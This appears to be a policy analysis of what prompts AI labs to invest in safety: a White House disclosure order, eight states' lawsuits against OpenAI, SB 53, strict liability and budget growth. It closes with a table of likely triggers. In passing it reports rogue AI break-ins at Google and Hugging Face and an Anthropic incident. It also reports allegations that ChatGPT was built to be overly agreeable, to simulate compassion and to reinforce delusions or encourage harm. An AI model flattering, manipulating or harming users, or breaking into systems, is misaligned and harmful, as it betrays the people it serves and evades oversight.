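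*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa incident spurred the first action by the White House's AI task force. The White House ordered the frontier labs to disclose any known incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of the labs. Officials treated the visa incident as a warning even though it was harmless, whereas Google had decided that its own harmless break-ins didn't warrant disclosure.

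Incidents can also change which laws are politically possible. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a campaign group that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim blames several mistakes, above all the group's failure to foresee the backlash against rogue AI incidents. Voters were probably worried about AI for other reasons too, so the incidents may not be the only cause of the political change.

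### Eight states go to court

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also say that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about these risks.

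The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to award penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. Such a restriction would burden the company far more than adding another set of parental controls, because it could stop work on future models.

The potential damages are large too. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the suits. That is almost twice OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. OpenAI might well pay much less, since only eight states sued it in October, while 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

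OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August, so the October lawsuits can't explain it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) mentions the launch and says the company already faced dozens of private suits. Florida had sued in June. That month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of states was investigating the company. Legal pressure is a plausible cause, but OpenAI had been adding safeguards for teenagers since the Raine lawsuit and might have launched the product anyway.

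The legal pressure did follow harm, or at least alleged harm, to users. The Hugging Face break-in also led to legal pressure. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of states argues that OpenAI's actions may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Failures seem to have prompted government pressure on labs more clearly here than in the case of SB 53.

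### Would strict liability make labs look ahead?

The incidents have also increased interest in strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it was neither careless nor malicious. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for injuries the animal causes, whatever precautions they took. An AI lab would similarly have to pay for harm its models cause.

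Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the lab would pay for that harm, so it saves money by buying the safeguard. Under a negligence rule, the lab pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. If courts don't consider this safeguard part of reasonable care, the lab gains nothing by buying it.

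The argument assumes that managers estimate losses in advance and act on the estimate. Cyert and March doubted that firms behave this way. If they were right, strict liability would strengthen labs' response to failures by making failures more expensive, but it would have little effect until a lab, or perhaps a close rival, lost a case. A researcher could test this by checking whether labs add safeguards when a legislature passes such a law or only after the first big judgment. Insurance could prompt labs to act sooner, because premiums are due every year whether or not anything goes wrong.

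As with nuclear plants, liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because even a lab with $131 billion can't pay for a catastrophe that costs trillions. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, and that it might curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Developers who give models away earn little from them and can't control how people use them, so unlimited liability could ruin them. A lab that must pay for accidents at a law firm using its model may prefer to offer legal services itself.

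Kahn cites an Axios report that officials at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately begun planning for the political and public backlash to a catastrophic incident, most likely a cyberattack. Such planning combines foresight with fear of outside pressure. It could lead a lab to invest in better safeguards, or just to prepare its public response.

### Did safety grow faster than everything else?

No lab has published figures for safety's share of its staff or compute over several years, so we can't tell whether safety grew faster than the rest of the business. Anthropic's 6% figure covers one week in July 2026, and there is nothing to compare it with. Josh You's figures imply that the company's yearly rate of compute spending rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, so spending on safety compute would have had to grow as fast to keep its share.

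Measuring safety investment by staff instead of compute could give a different result, because companies usually add people much more slowly than chips. A lab might keep a tenth of its researchers on safety while giving them a shrinking fraction of its compute. The OpenAI team that was promised 20% of the company's 2023 compute made roughly this complaint.

As with OpenAI's wider monitoring, growth doesn't explain why Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards. But it can explain much of the rise in their cost since then, because the filters check more conversations as traffic increases.

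Revenue growth can also subject a lab to new legal requirements. SB 53's rules for large developers apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to BillTrack50. A lab that crosses that threshold and hires people to write its framework may seem to be spending on safety because it has more money, when it is complying with the law.

The White House deadlines won't settle the question, because none of the commitments requires a company to publish its safety staffing or compute. The outside auditors might see those figures, but the public may not.

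The table gives the most likely trigger for each investment. For the commitments not yet due, it gives the likely trigger if the companies fulfill them.

| Investment | Most likely trigger | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preparation of ASL-3 safeguards, early 2025 | Foresight, after a satisfactory test result | High |
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 but not Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | A test result that fell short of a written standard | High |
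| Safety frameworks published under SB 53 | Foresight at labs that already had one, and the law at others | Moderate |
| Systems for reporting incidents to California | SB 53, which followed no particular incident | High |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Lawsuits and publicity after alleged harm to users | Moderate |
| Work to disclose incidents under the October 2026 order | Government pressure after an Anthropic incident | High |
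| Outside auditor at Nvidia, due by 31 December 2026 | Government pressure after other companies' incidents | High |
| Outside auditors at OpenAI and Anthropic, due the same day | Government pressure and their own break-ins | Moderate |
| Gradual rise in safety research compute | Budget growth | Low |
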